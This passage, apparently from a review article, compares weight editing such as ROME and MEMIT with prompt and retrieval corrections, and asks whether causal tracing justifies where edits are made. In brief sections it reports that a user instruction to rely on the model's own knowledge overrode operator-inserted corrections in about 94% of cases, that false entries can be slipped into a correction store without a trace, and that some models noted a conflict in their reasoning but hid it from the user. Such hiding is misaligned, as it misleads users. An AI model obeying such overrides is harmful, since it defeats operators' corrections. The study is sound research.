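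Wording mattered more than any property of the model. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course" changed how often the model kept its stored answer by 95 percentage points, although the abstract gives the largest such change as 80. Replacing the one-sentence correction with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models follow the correction more often, by a median of 19 points. The Pythia models followed the correction less often when true statements about other capitals came between it and the question. Systems that retrieve several facts at once may have the same problem. Because wording has such a large effect, a result for one template, such as IKE's or "Imagine that", is weak evidence of how the same model treats corrections in general.

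*LMEnt* (2025) tested corrections such as "The capital of France is Rome" on a 1-billion-parameter model at successive points in its training. At the first point, the model followed between 58% and 78% of them. After about one pass through the training data, it had become much harder to correct on facts whose subject and answer often appear together in that data. Differences between model families can't explain the change, because the model was the same throughout.

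A model may accept a correction and still answer wrongly if the question also needs a fact from memory. If the prompt corrects Messi's club to Inter Miami and then asks which league he plays in, the model has to ignore the club it remembers but still recall Inter Miami's league. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested models on two-link questions of this kind. Some answers ignored the new premise, and others applied it where the model should have used what it knew. Simple fine-tuning helped little. *Task Matters* (2025) found that a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory lowered every model's performance on all the tasks that required knowledge.

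### Reasoning about the correction

A reasoning model has more chances to detect that a correction contradicts the facts stored in its weights, but it may still follow the correction. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gave false passages to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and to DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning. Both adopted the false answer in 78% of cases. In its written reasoning, R1 identified the conflict but explicitly deferred to the text the user had supplied.

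A correction in the prompt fails more often when other evidence supports the old answer. *CRANE* (2026) studied models that reason about images as well as text. With IKE, Qwen2.5-VL scored 23.7% under normal conditions and 6.1% when the image contradicted the correction. In its reasoning, the model typically described the image, mentioned the correction and then rejected it in favor of what the image showed. Changing the weights also had limited success, with fine-tuning scoring only 22.4% on such conflicts in another model, Vision-R1.

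Models also reject updates that are already in their weights. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) examined cases where a trained model was right when it answered immediately but wrong when it reasoned first. In these cases, the model recalled the new fact, called it fictional and went back to what it had learned earlier. The new facts included a claim that Japan's official language is Swedish, so this response was reasonable. Llama 3.1 lost less accuracy when it reasoned first, and its reasoning was shorter. The edited model whose reasoning led from Dagobert to Clovis I is a similar case.

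Weight edits have not been shown to overcome a model's resistance to corrections in general, but they have worked better than prompting in some cases. The clearest is Qwen3-14B, where ROME corrected more single facts than SCR did. For a direct question to one of the large commercial models, a plain instruction to use the correction is probably enough.

### The correction goes to the wrong question

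A retrieval system also has to judge correctly whether a stored correction applies to a question. Singh tested this with a system that could repeat the stored answer, let the model reason from the retrieved text, or ignore the store and let the model answer from its own knowledge. The system used a match only if it passed fixed thresholds, or gates.

These gates made the system worse on MQuAKE's counterfactual questions, by up to 15.87 percentage points. Raising the required confidence from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions, because the system's confidence in wrong matches was above 0.97. A wrong sentence could score 0.98 when the right one scored 0.99, so no cut-off on the top score could separate good matches from bad ones.

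Singh then trained a small model to judge the matches by how far the best one stood out from the rest. This raised accuracy by 15.9 points in two of the tests, which seemed to show that the model made better scope decisions. To find out how much more a better router could add, Singh tried every available action on 1,689 questions from three datasets and recorded which actions gave the right answer. A perfect router, which always picks a successful action if there is one, would have answered 78.74% correctly. A one-line rule that never ignored the store did exactly as well. It repeated the stored answer where possible and otherwise let the model reason from the retrieved text.

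The possible gain from better routing was 0.00 points. Every question asked for the corrected answer, so the uncorrected answer was wrong by design. Ignoring the store succeeded on only 19 questions, and another action also succeeded on each of them. The trained model had helped only by switching off harmful gates.

To create questions that no correction covered, Singh removed the relevant correction from the store for about half the sample. The possible gain from a perfect router rose to 4.2 points. Almost all of it came from the questions whose correction was missing, where the gain was 7.85 points, compared with 0.25 on the others. If a share $p$ of the questions has no correction, the overall gain is

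$$G(p) = 0.25\,(1-p) + 7.85\,p$$

With $p = 0.52$, this gives the reported 4.2. If 99 in 100 questions to a service were unrelated to any correction, it would give 7.8. The 7.8 is only an illustration, because the test questions were unusually hard to reject. They came from the same datasets as the corrections still in the store, while most questions to a real service would not resemble any correction.

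### What a locality score for retrieval means

Singh concludes that a good scope decision cannot raise scores on the usual benchmarks. This is true of the questions in the routing experiment, but CounterFact also has questions about neighboring subjects, for which the right decision is to ignore the correction. In Singh's appendix, the unedited model scores 100 on these questions and 100 on zsRE's unrelated questions.

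| Model | Repair | CounterFact, neighboring subjects | zsRE, unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Retrieved correction | 46.1 | 88.6 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 69.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Retrieved correction | 41.2 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 94.9 | 98.3 |

ROME did clearly better than prompt correction on CounterFact with both models, and on zsRE with Qwen2.5-7B. This is among the strongest results in favor of editing weights, but it applies only to retrieval without a good filter and to one edit at a time, since ROME loses its locality after a few dozen edits. Tang and colleagues also attribute the poor locality of ordinary retrieval to the lack of a filter.

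Changing the test questions nearly doubled retrieval's score on GPT-J, from 46.1 to 88.6. A high locality score for a retrieval method may therefore mean only that the unrelated questions were easy to recognize as unrelated. High accuracy on corrected facts is not evidence that a method can tell which questions a correction applies to, because a system that applies a correction to every question can score just as well.

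The number of corrections in the store matters too. In a test with 400 corrections on GPT-2 XL, Singh's system had a locality of only 56.7% when it accepted the best match regardless of the runner-up. Requiring a clear lead over the runner-up raised this to 100%. A test with only one correction in the store has no runner-up, so it can't reveal this problem or show that the requirement solves it. The system still often wrongly applied corrections to questions about another property of the same subject. Checking whether the question concerned the corrected relation lowered the rate of these errors from 97% to 67%.

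### The retrieved text lacks the answer

Retrieval can return the wrong evidence even when the scope decision is sound. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 4 or 8 billion parameters on 283 real updates from cancer research, published from 2025 onward. Each update states whether one treatment is better than, worse than or no different from another. Retrieval by matching words raised accuracy on the direct question by 11 percentage points, but the right evidence was among the first three results only about 40% of the time, and the models often used the retrieved text poorly.

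When the researchers put the correct evidence in the prompt themselves, accuracy rose by 20 to 50 points, depending on the kind of question, so a large part of the problem was finding the evidence. Changing the weights avoids that search. MEMIT gained 21 points on the direct question, more than retrieval did, but AlphaEdit lost 9, and both damaged answers about neighboring medical facts. Continued training, which does not use a diagnosis, produced the best weight changes. It gained 49 points on the direct question and 36 on paraphrases, although the models later lost much of their gain on earlier updates.

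Retrieved text can also be accurate and relevant but too vague. Suppose the store says only that Messi has joined a club in Major League Soccer. A model asked for the club should reply that it can't tell, but it might instead pick any club in the league. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested this with questions about which disease a drug treats. Some of the retrieved pages named the disease, some named only a broader category, and some named neither. For example, the answer for lovastatin is familial hyperlipidemia, but the page mentions only hyperlipidemia. The models chose among five diseases and a sixth option that said there was not enough information. The table gives the results in percent.

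| Model | What the page names | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | The disease | 71.7 | 3.8 | 24.5 |
| | Only the category | 26.5 | 18.1 | 55.3 |
| | Neither | 13.8 | 2.5 | 83.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | The disease | 77.4 | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| | Only the category | 37.2 | 44.7 | 18.1 |
| | Neither | 30.6 | 24.4 | 45.0 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | The disease | 72.6 | 7.5 | 19.8 |
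| | Only the category | 30.2 | 26.5 | 43.3 |
| | Neither | 15.0 | 10.0 | 75.0 |

The three kinds of page came with different questions, which may have differed in difficulty, so Rayeed and colleagues compared each model's answers with and without the page. Averaged over the three models, a page with only the category raised the rate of declining to answer by 13.8 points less than a page with neither name, and raised the share of wrong answers by 7.7 points more. The difference in declining was large for OLMo 2 and Granite but close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B, which already behaved differently on the two sets of questions without any page.

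A second experiment kept the questions the same and used two versions of 130 pages that named the disease. One version replaced the disease with its category, and the other removed the sentences that mentioned the disease. With the category version, the models declined to answer 17.4 points less often, and their rate of wrong answers was 5.1 points higher. All three models, including Qwen2.5-7B, changed in the same direction, so the category name itself can prompt a guess.

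The obvious remedies did little. Telling the models to decline when a page names only a broad category made them decline more often on every kind of page, and lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on pages that did name the disease. A model with 14 billion parameters was no more accurate on the category pages than one with 7 billion. When the models had to write an answer instead of choosing from options, 17.5% to 45% of their replies gave the category itself, which is not a false claim about the disease.

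These experiments test retrieval in medicine, with a repeat on species in ecology, rather than the correction of stored facts. They apply to a store whose entries are news reports or web pages. A store of complete triples avoids the problem because each entry contains the new object. Weight edits like ROME also avoid it, because they can't start until someone supplies the exact object. Neither method can update Messi's club from a report that is too vague to name it.

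False text is harder to guard against. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 9.9 points for a Qwen model and 13.0 for a Hunyuan model when they had no extra text. With misleading text, the gain shrank to 2 or 3 points for Qwen, and in one condition reasoning lowered Hunyuan's accuracy. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that models most often adopt a conflicting document's answer without mentioning any conflict. Gemini and two open models frequently noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user. A person who reads only the answer then can't tell that a false entry in the store has replaced a correct fact.

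### Releasing the model without the store

If a company keeps its corrections in a separate store, people who download the model's published weights get the uncorrected model. The corrections reach them only if the company also publishes the store and the retrieval software, and users choose to use both. A weight edit is already included in the download.

Here weight edits do better than a prompt correction almost by definition. How much better depends on the method: AlphaEdit kept working through more than 1,000 edits, but ROME and MEMIT did not. People who download a model edited with AlphaEdit would get most of the corrected facts but few of the facts that follow from them. They may also compress the model or train it further, so a developer would need to check that the edits survive both.

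### Users who control the input

A correction in the prompt fails if the user leaves it out, which anyone running the model at home can do. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add the correction to every request so that users can't remove it. Even then, a user who can add instructions may be able to disable the correction by telling the model to rely on its own knowledge. In tests by Jeripity Venkata, that instruction made GPT-5.5 disregard the supplied sentence in about 94% of cases. A weight edit should resist such an instruction better, because the corrected fact is then part of what the model recalls.

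If one false sentence in the prompt can override what a model learned in training, there is little reason to expect an edited fact to withstand it. Merely distracting text can also make an edit fail. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) measured an edit success rate of 90.9% when nothing came before the question, and a lower rate when the question followed a sentence built around words related to the old or the new object. In the Messi example, a sentence about the Eiffel Tower might be enough to make the model answer Paris again. A weight edit stays in place when a user removes the correction from the prompt, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to hold when a user contradicts it.

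Singh points out that anyone who can write to the store can insert false facts quickly and, unless the system keeps a log, without leaving a trace. Singh recommends the same access controls for the store as for the weights.

### Removing a fact

A prompt correction can't remove a fact from a model, such as a private person's address, because the fact stays in the weights and can reappear whenever the correction is missing. Deleting an entry from a store is easy and complete, which Singh connects to the legal right to have personal data erased. But this doesn't remove an address that the model learned in training.

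Weight edits look better than prompt corrections on a narrow test. In GPT-J, ROME cut the old object's probability by more than half far more often than IKE, which puts the correction in the prompt. But locate-then-edit methods such as ROME have no step that erases the old fact, and the edited model can still give the old answer. In one case it answered "Madrid" when a question referred to Spain indirectly, through Picasso. In another it answered "Hercules" when it reasoned before answering.

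*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) studies how to undo edits, and *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) studies how to find facts that remain hidden after them. Both seem to assume that the old fact can survive the edit. A leftover trace of Paris Saint-Germain is at most a nuisance to someone who wants Messi's club updated, but when someone wants an address removed, the edit has failed if even one question still brings it out.

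## What does a win for the prompt say about the diagnosis?

Weight-editing methods such as ROME are based on a diagnosis, a claim about where the model stores a fact, and Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for that claim. If a prompt corrects the fact equally well, the diagnosis could still be right, but the edit's success is no reason to prefer a method that needs one. To learn what the diagnosis contributes, researchers have to make the same edit in other parts of the model.

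### From a working edit to a claim about storage

The argument about Messi's club starts with causal tracing, which points to the middle-layer MLP blocks at the last token of his name. If those blocks store his club, changing them should change the model's answer. A researcher edits one block, the model answers Inter Miami, and the researcher concludes that the blocks stored the club.

The premises can all be true and the conclusion false, because an edit to some other layer might also have produced Inter Miami. The value of a success therefore depends on how often edits succeed in the wrong place. Let $D$ be the claim that a component stores the fact and $S$ a successful edit to that component. Bayes' rule gives

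$$\frac{P(D\mid S)}{P(\text{not }D\mid S)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(S\mid D)}{P(S\mid \text{not }D)}$$

Hase and colleagues' figures for GPT-J give a rough idea of the last fraction. On a scale where 1 means the new answer became certain, ROME's edits averaged 0.99 at its default layer and above 0.96 at every other layer tested except the last. If these were success rates, and the diagnosis had an even chance of being right beforehand, a successful edit would multiply the odds that the diagnosis is right by at most $0.99/0.96$, or about 1.03. That would raise the probability from 50% to 50.8%.

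A weaker edit can make the diagnosis look better. In Wang and Veitch's truthfulness experiment, a simple heuristic edit gave very different results on the 16 diagnosed attention heads than on 16 random ones. The difference often disappeared when they optimized the edit for each set. ROME also optimizes the value it writes, so its successes are closer to the optimized case.

### Why the prompt does not refute the diagnosis

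A successful prompt correction is little evidence for or against the diagnosis. Attention can copy "Inter Miami" from the input wherever the weights store "Paris Saint-Germain", so the prompt is about equally likely to work whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

A win for the prompt does change the practical argument for a method based on a diagnosis. A developer might choose ROME because it rests on an account of how the model stores facts and because it works. If a sentence in the prompt works as well, the second reason no longer favors ROME. The developer may still want the correction in the weights, for example to publish the model without a separate store of corrections, but that isn't a reason to locate the fact first.

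Comparing ROME with a prompt is also a poor test of the diagnosis because they differ in two ways. Only ROME uses a diagnosis, and it stores the correction in the weights rather than in the input. Four repairs are enough to separate the effects of these differences. The scores in the table are invented.

| Repair | Correction held in | Diagnosis chooses the place? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME at the diagnosed layer | weights | yes | 90 |
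| ROME at other layers | weights | no | 70 |
| Context distillation or plain fine-tuning, without a diagnosed site | weights | no | 75 |
| Prompt correction | input | no | 95 |

The two versions of ROME differ only in where they make the edit, so the 20-point gap between them here is the value of the diagnosis. The gap of −5 points between ROME at other layers and the trained model comes from how each method changes the weights. Context distillation trains a model to answer without the correction as it did with it, so comparing it with the prompt isolates the effect of holding the correction in the weights instead of the prompt. Context distillation scores 20 points lower than the prompt. Plain fine-tuning is a less exact comparison because it trains the model toward the new answer rather than toward the prompted model's behavior.

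The three gaps add up to the comparison most papers report:

$$90-95 = (90-70)+(70-75)+(75-95) = 20-5-20 = -5$$

The prompt beats ROME by five points even though the diagnosis improved the edit by 20 points. With different results, ROME could beat the prompt even if the diagnosis had not improved the edit at all.

A fair test would use the same facts, scoring and tuning effort for all four repairs. It would also try several alternative sites, because a single site might be unusually good or bad. None of the experiments below includes all four repairs.

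### Moving the same edit to other layers

Hase and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of edits at diagnosed layers and at other layers. They drew 652 facts from about a tenth of CounterFact and applied ROME to nine of GPT-J's 28 layers, one at a time.

Their main measure of success is the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{P_{\text{after}}(o^*\mid s,r)-P_{\text{before}}(o^*\mid s,r)}{1-P_{\text{before}}(o^*\mid s,r)}$$

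If an edit raised the probability of Inter Miami from 2% to 90%, the score would be $0.88/0.98$, or about 0.90. They scaled the tracing effect the same way, from 0 for no recovery of the old answer to 1 for full recovery. For each layer, they restored five neighboring MLP blocks together and used the token with the largest effect.

If tracing finds the best place to edit, facts with a strong effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there. They were very slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and editing success. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

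In Hase and colleagues' regression across all layers, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance in the rewrite score. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised that by only 0.1 percentage points.

ROME's average score was above 0.96 at every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the gap between the last layer and the rest. The 94.7% therefore doesn't mean that ROME needs a carefully chosen layer. The researchers had also tuned the methods so that their rewrite scores did not exceed 99%. Nearly every edit scored close to that limit, so no diagnosis could have predicted much.

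A diagnosis could help more with paraphrased questions, where the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. For neighboring subjects, the figures were 1.1% and 1.5%. All these gains are statistically detectable but too small to help much in choosing a layer.

Another possibility is that most facts are spread over so many layers that an edit anywhere changes part of them. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The result was almost the same, with tracing raising the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%. They also replaced causal tracing with a method that sets internal states to zero and measures the lost probability, but this didn't help either.

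### Making the edit more like the trace

Causal tracing restores the model's original answer to a prompt corrupted with noise, while ROME makes the model give a new answer to a clean prompt. Hase and colleagues tried to reduce this difference with four variants of the editing task. The table shows how much of the variance in the rewrite score a regression explained using the layer alone, and how much it explained once the tracing effect was added.

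| Task | What the edit has to do for Messi | ROME | Fine-tuning of five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edit | Make Inter Miami more probable | 94.7 → 94.8 | 77.5 → 77.7 |
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the answer the model gave when noise hid his name | 29.4 → 31.0 | 75.1 → 75.2 |
| Fact Erasure | Make Paris Saint-Germain less probable | 85.7 → 85.8 | 69.8 → 70.0 |
| Fact Amplification | Make Paris Saint-Germain more probable | 88.0 → 88.0 | 42.4 → 43.6 |
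| Fact Forcing | Produce Paris Saint-Germain although noise hides his name | 42.2 → 42.5 | 63.4 → 66.6 |

Fact Forcing matches causal tracing most closely, in both its noised input and its goal. Tracing also helped most there, adding 3.2 points when the researchers fine-tuned five layers and 2.7 when they fine-tuned one, but only 0.3 when they used ROME. Hase and colleagues attribute the gain to the noise, because the variants that share Fact Forcing's target or direction show no such gain.

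Fact Forcing, which trains a model to name Messi's club even when noise hides his name, has little practical use. Even on this task, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace. Erasure is more relevant to someone who wants to remove a private address. Across the study's four editing methods, tracing added at most 0.3 points to the prediction of how well erasure worked, though one might expect a fact's location to matter most for deleting it.

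### Averages and individual facts

Meng and colleagues found that tracing and ROME's success matched on average over many facts. That can be true even if tracing the fact about Messi's club is no guide to editing it.

Even the averages don't always agree, as a test on masked diffusion models shows. These language models fill in masked positions over several steps and don't have to write from left to right. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in two of them, LLaDA and Dream. They then moved a four-layer edit up through each model, one layer at a time, and measured how often it produced the new answer.

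The tracing effect and the edit's success had a rank correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the layers in the same order. Neighboring positions of the edit share three of their four layers, so these correlations rest on fewer independent measurements than there are positions. Both are correlations across layers, with the results averaged over facts, whereas the −0.13 in GPT-J is a correlation across facts at one layer, so the 0.98 doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues.

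A fault in causal tracing is unlikely to explain the low figure for Dream. Park and Jo located where the model recalls facts in two other ways, by estimating each MLP block's influence from gradients and by setting MLP outputs to zero. In Dream, both methods agreed with tracing at 0.98, but all three were poor guides to which layers to edit.

The trace of a single fact can also change with the wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring how models store facts, causal tracing placed "Paris" at layer 16 when the prompt described the Eiffel Tower with the words "is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a sentence about the city's most iconic structure. Two phrasings about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but a stored fact shouldn't move when someone rewords the question. The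 trace may partly reflect how the model processes a particular sentence, which would make it a less reliable guide to editing the fact.

### Does tracing answer another question?

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing does find the hidden states that carry information about the old answer, but that finding the weights where a change best produces a new answer is a different task. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so a strong enough edit at one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. The researchers suggest that many layers could store any given fact and that some of them happen to do so.

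They also point out a difficulty with this idea. Swapping a transformer's layers usually ruins it, because later layers depend on the right information from earlier ones, so it is surprising that a fact can enter at so many depths.

If tracing and editing do answer different questions, the poor correlation is not evidence against the diagnosis, but a defender of the diagnosis then can't count ROME's successful edits as evidence for it.

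The diagnosis does seem to help with one choice, which token to edit at. ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject's name than elsewhere, as tracing suggests. Hase and colleagues note that this, too, is a result about averages, and that testing individual facts would give stronger evidence. In both of Park and Jo's diffusion models, edits also worked best at the last token of the name, and much worse at tokens after it.

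An edit can also work when one of its assumptions is false. MEMIT divides a change among several layers as if a push at layer 4 would keep the same direction by layer 8. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* with 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. The cosine similarity between the push and the change it caused at layer 8 was 0.34 for layer 4 and 0.72 for layer 7, where 1 means the same direction. The pushes are roughly right at best, but MEMIT still works to some extent because they point partly toward the goal.

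Failed edits can be just as misleading. In Park and Jo's tests, LLaDA gave 92% of the new answers correctly when they were one token long, but only 27% when they were four tokens long. The optimization had covered only fully masked answers, while LLaDA reveals a long answer in stages. After Park and Jo included partly revealed answers, success rose from 27% to 73% with the same layers and the same update formula, so the original low score was weak evidence that the edit was in the wrong place.

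Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) traced facts in six models and edited the six neighboring layers with the largest total effect. Causal tracing only restores the old answer, so it doesn't measure which layer is best for steering the model toward the new answer, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a way to find that layer. Park and Jo tested this directly by trying edits at different layers and keeping the layers that worked best.

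### A diagnosis that improved the edit

Some diagnoses have passed the test that causal tracing failed. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree with the criticism of causal tracing. In their experiments, edits guided by causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than training the whole model, and sometimes did worse. They attribute this to the kind of diagnosis, because methods that measure only effects on the final answer may favor the components that extract a fact and put it into words, and miss the earlier components that look it up.

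To find the lookup stage for facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the sport from the hidden state after each layer. The layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly are probably the ones that add the sport to the athlete's representation. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so for those facts they first identified the components that directly affect the answer, then the MLP blocks that contribute most through those components.

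They then ran the same kind of fine-tuning on different parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The training rewarded the new answers, the preservation of other facts and good predictions on general text. Each run changed either the lookup MLPs, the components found by causal tracing, randomly chosen MLPs, all the MLPs or the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random selections had the same number of trainable parameters. This design comes close to comparing a diagnosed site with other sites.

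The edits changed which sport the model associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes. When the questions were multiple-choice, edits to the lookup MLPs beat every other selection by more than 40% at producing the new answer. On CounterFact, these edits also did best on multiple-choice and paraphrased questions and did slightly less damage to neighboring facts.

Another test measured whether the old facts could still be recovered. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited model on the original sports of half the athletes, then asked it about the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the lost accuracy after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. A prompt correction can't pass this test, because it leaves the old facts in the weights.

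These results are evidence that the diagnosis helped, because editing random MLPs or all the MLPs with the same training worked less well. If MLPs in general were the right place to edit, those runs should have done as well. But when the task was to change every athlete in one sport to golf, most choices of where to edit worked about equally well. The relearning test was informative for only one of the tasks, because on the others relearning was too easy or too hard regardless of where the edit was made.

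Probes also showed that the old sport largely disappeared from the hidden states after edits to the lookup MLPs. This is weaker evidence, because Guo and colleagues had chosen those layers using the same kind of probe, so training them would probably change the probe results. The multiple-choice and relearning tests don't have this problem.

The multi-hop results from Zhang and colleagues support another diagnosis in a similar way. Their extra edit with two-link prompts helped GPT-J when it was made in the later layers but not in the early ones. The prompts were the same, so the choice of layers must have mattered. The comparison shows that an edit in layers 16 to 20 reaches a process that an early edit misses, but comparing two groups of layers can't show that the facts are stored in those layers specifically. Redundant Editing is weaker evidence for the same diagnosis because it damaged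 so many neighboring facts.

### Training the prompt's effect into the weights

Context distillation is the natural link between a weight edit and a prompt. Let $c$ be the correction, $q$ the question, $\theta_0$ the original weights and $\theta$ the weights in training. The aim is to make the following difference as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{distill}}=D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid c,q)\,\Vert\,P_{\theta}(\cdot\mid q)\big)$$

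$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the original model, with the correction in its input, gives Inter Miami 90%, Paris Saint-Germain 6% and all other answers 4%. Distillation trains the model to give those probabilities without the correction. Plain fine-tuning would train it to give Inter Miami 100%, which makes the model more likely to overfit to one sentence.

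*In-Context Editing* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) develops a variant of this idea. Its method changes the weights, and the edited model needs no correction in its input. The "Imagine that" prompt that Cohen and colleagues tested on RippleEdits is also known as in-context editing, but it leaves the weights unchanged.

A drawback of ordinary distillation is that the prompted model may itself get the answer wrong, and the training would then copy the mistake. Qi and colleagues therefore add the fine-tuning loss, which pushes directly toward the new answer. They also replace the original weights in the target with the current ones:

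$$L = L_{\text{fine-tune}}+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\theta}(\cdot\mid c,q)\,\Vert\,P_{\theta}(\cdot\mid q)\big)$$

At each step, they hold the first distribution fixed and move the second toward it. GPT-4 writes the correction text. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-chat as percentages. FT-L and FT-M are two forms of fine-tuning.

| Method | zsRE: reliability | Portability | Locality | Wikidata counterfactuals: reliability | Portability | Locality |
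|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.7 | 52.9 | 26.6 | 98.7 | 42.5 | 21.1 |
| MEMIT | 95.6 | 52.7 | 24.8 | 98.1 | 44.2 | 19.5 |
| FT-L | 43.6 | 43.9 | 51.4 | 36.1 | 29.4 | 38.4 |
| FT-M | 100 | 54.5 | 53.8 | 100 | 72.4 | 40.8 |
| In-Context Editing | 100 | 55.5 | 57.0 | 100 | 73.5 | 45.9 |

In-Context Editing did much better than ROME on locality, and on portability for the Wikidata edits. But FT-M had most of that lead over ROME without distillation. Distillation added about one point to FT-M's portability score and three to five points to its locality score.

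The context itself does matter. When Qi and colleagues sampled the training text without the correction in context, portability fell from 55.5% to 46.0% on zsRE and from 73.5% to 67.3% on the Wikidata edits. But that version scored below FT-M, so part of the context's benefit came from making up for a weakness in the rest of the method.

This experiment can't measure the value of a diagnosis, because every method in it changed layers chosen by one. ROME edited layer 5, and all the others changed layers 4 to 8, which Qi and colleagues took from MEMIT. The table does show how much the procedure matters when the layers are the same. FT-L and FT-M both trained layers 4 to 8, but FT-L reached 43.6% reliability on zsRE and FT-M reached 100%. To measure the value of the diagnosis, someone would have to compare these results with those from distilling the correction into randomly chosen layers, or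 into the whole model.

Qi and colleagues also applied edits one after another to the same model. Across four datasets, In-Context Editing kept its reliability above 99%, while ROME's was at most 17.4% and MEMIT's at most 31.1%. They tested each fact only right after editing it, so the result shows that the model could still learn new corrections but not whether it retained earlier ones.

They object to leaving corrections in the prompt because the model then always needs the added text. As corrections accumulate, this text gets longer, takes more compute to process and may contain conflicts. Retrieval avoids most of this growth but, unlike a distilled correction, needs a search for every question.

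### Is retrieval a fair comparison?

Some researchers object to the comparison itself. In their paper on forward replay, Liu and colleagues exclude retrieval methods as "RAG rather than genuine parameter editing methods". RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) adds retrieved text to the input. Liu and colleagues mention that it depends on search quality, is constrained by input length, and adds delay and complexity. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, exclude retrieval for the same reason, that it does not change the model's parameters. The two papers share two authors, so these are not independent opinions.

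Other researchers count methods that leave the model's weights unchanged as editing. Park and Jo include external stores of corrections as one of three kinds of knowledge editing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) lists IKE, which corrects facts through a prompt with demonstrations, among the model-editing methods that preserve parameters.

Whether it is reasonable to leave retrieval out of the comparison depends on the paper's claim. Liu and colleagues propose a better way to compute targets for several layers. Comparing it with other ways of computing them is enough to test that claim, so a retrieval baseline would add nothing. But Chen and colleagues introduce knowledge editing as a remedy for knowledge that is incomplete, outdated or wrong. Readers who need that remedy have to know whether adding a stored sentence to the prompt would work better,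 even if retrieval doesn't count as editing. The comparison should include retrieval and measure its delay and search errors.

A more serious complaint is that the prompt contains the answer at test time. If the prompt includes the sentence "Messi plays for Inter Miami", the model can name his club by doing little more than copying. A high reliability score then shows only that the model can use information in its prompt, and doesn't measure what it has learned.

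The presence of the answer in the prompt is a good reason not to treat the prompt's score as evidence of stored knowledge, but a weaker reason to reject the prompt as a repair. ROME also receives the answer, since its optimizer searches for a value that makes "Inter Miami" probable. ROME receives it once, before anyone asks a question, while the prompt includes it with every question. This difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants the right club in the reply, as long as the system finds the correction when it is needed.

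The complaint also applies less to the other measures. The answer to a question about Messi's league is Major League Soccer, which the correction does not contain. On questions about his former teammates, having "Inter Miami" in the input is even a disadvantage.

The prompt has an unfair advantage when the experimenter supplies the right correction with each question, as in the test of IKE against ROME. A fair test would make the prompt system search for the right correction in a store that holds many others, include questions that no stored correction covers, and count every failed search as a failed repair.
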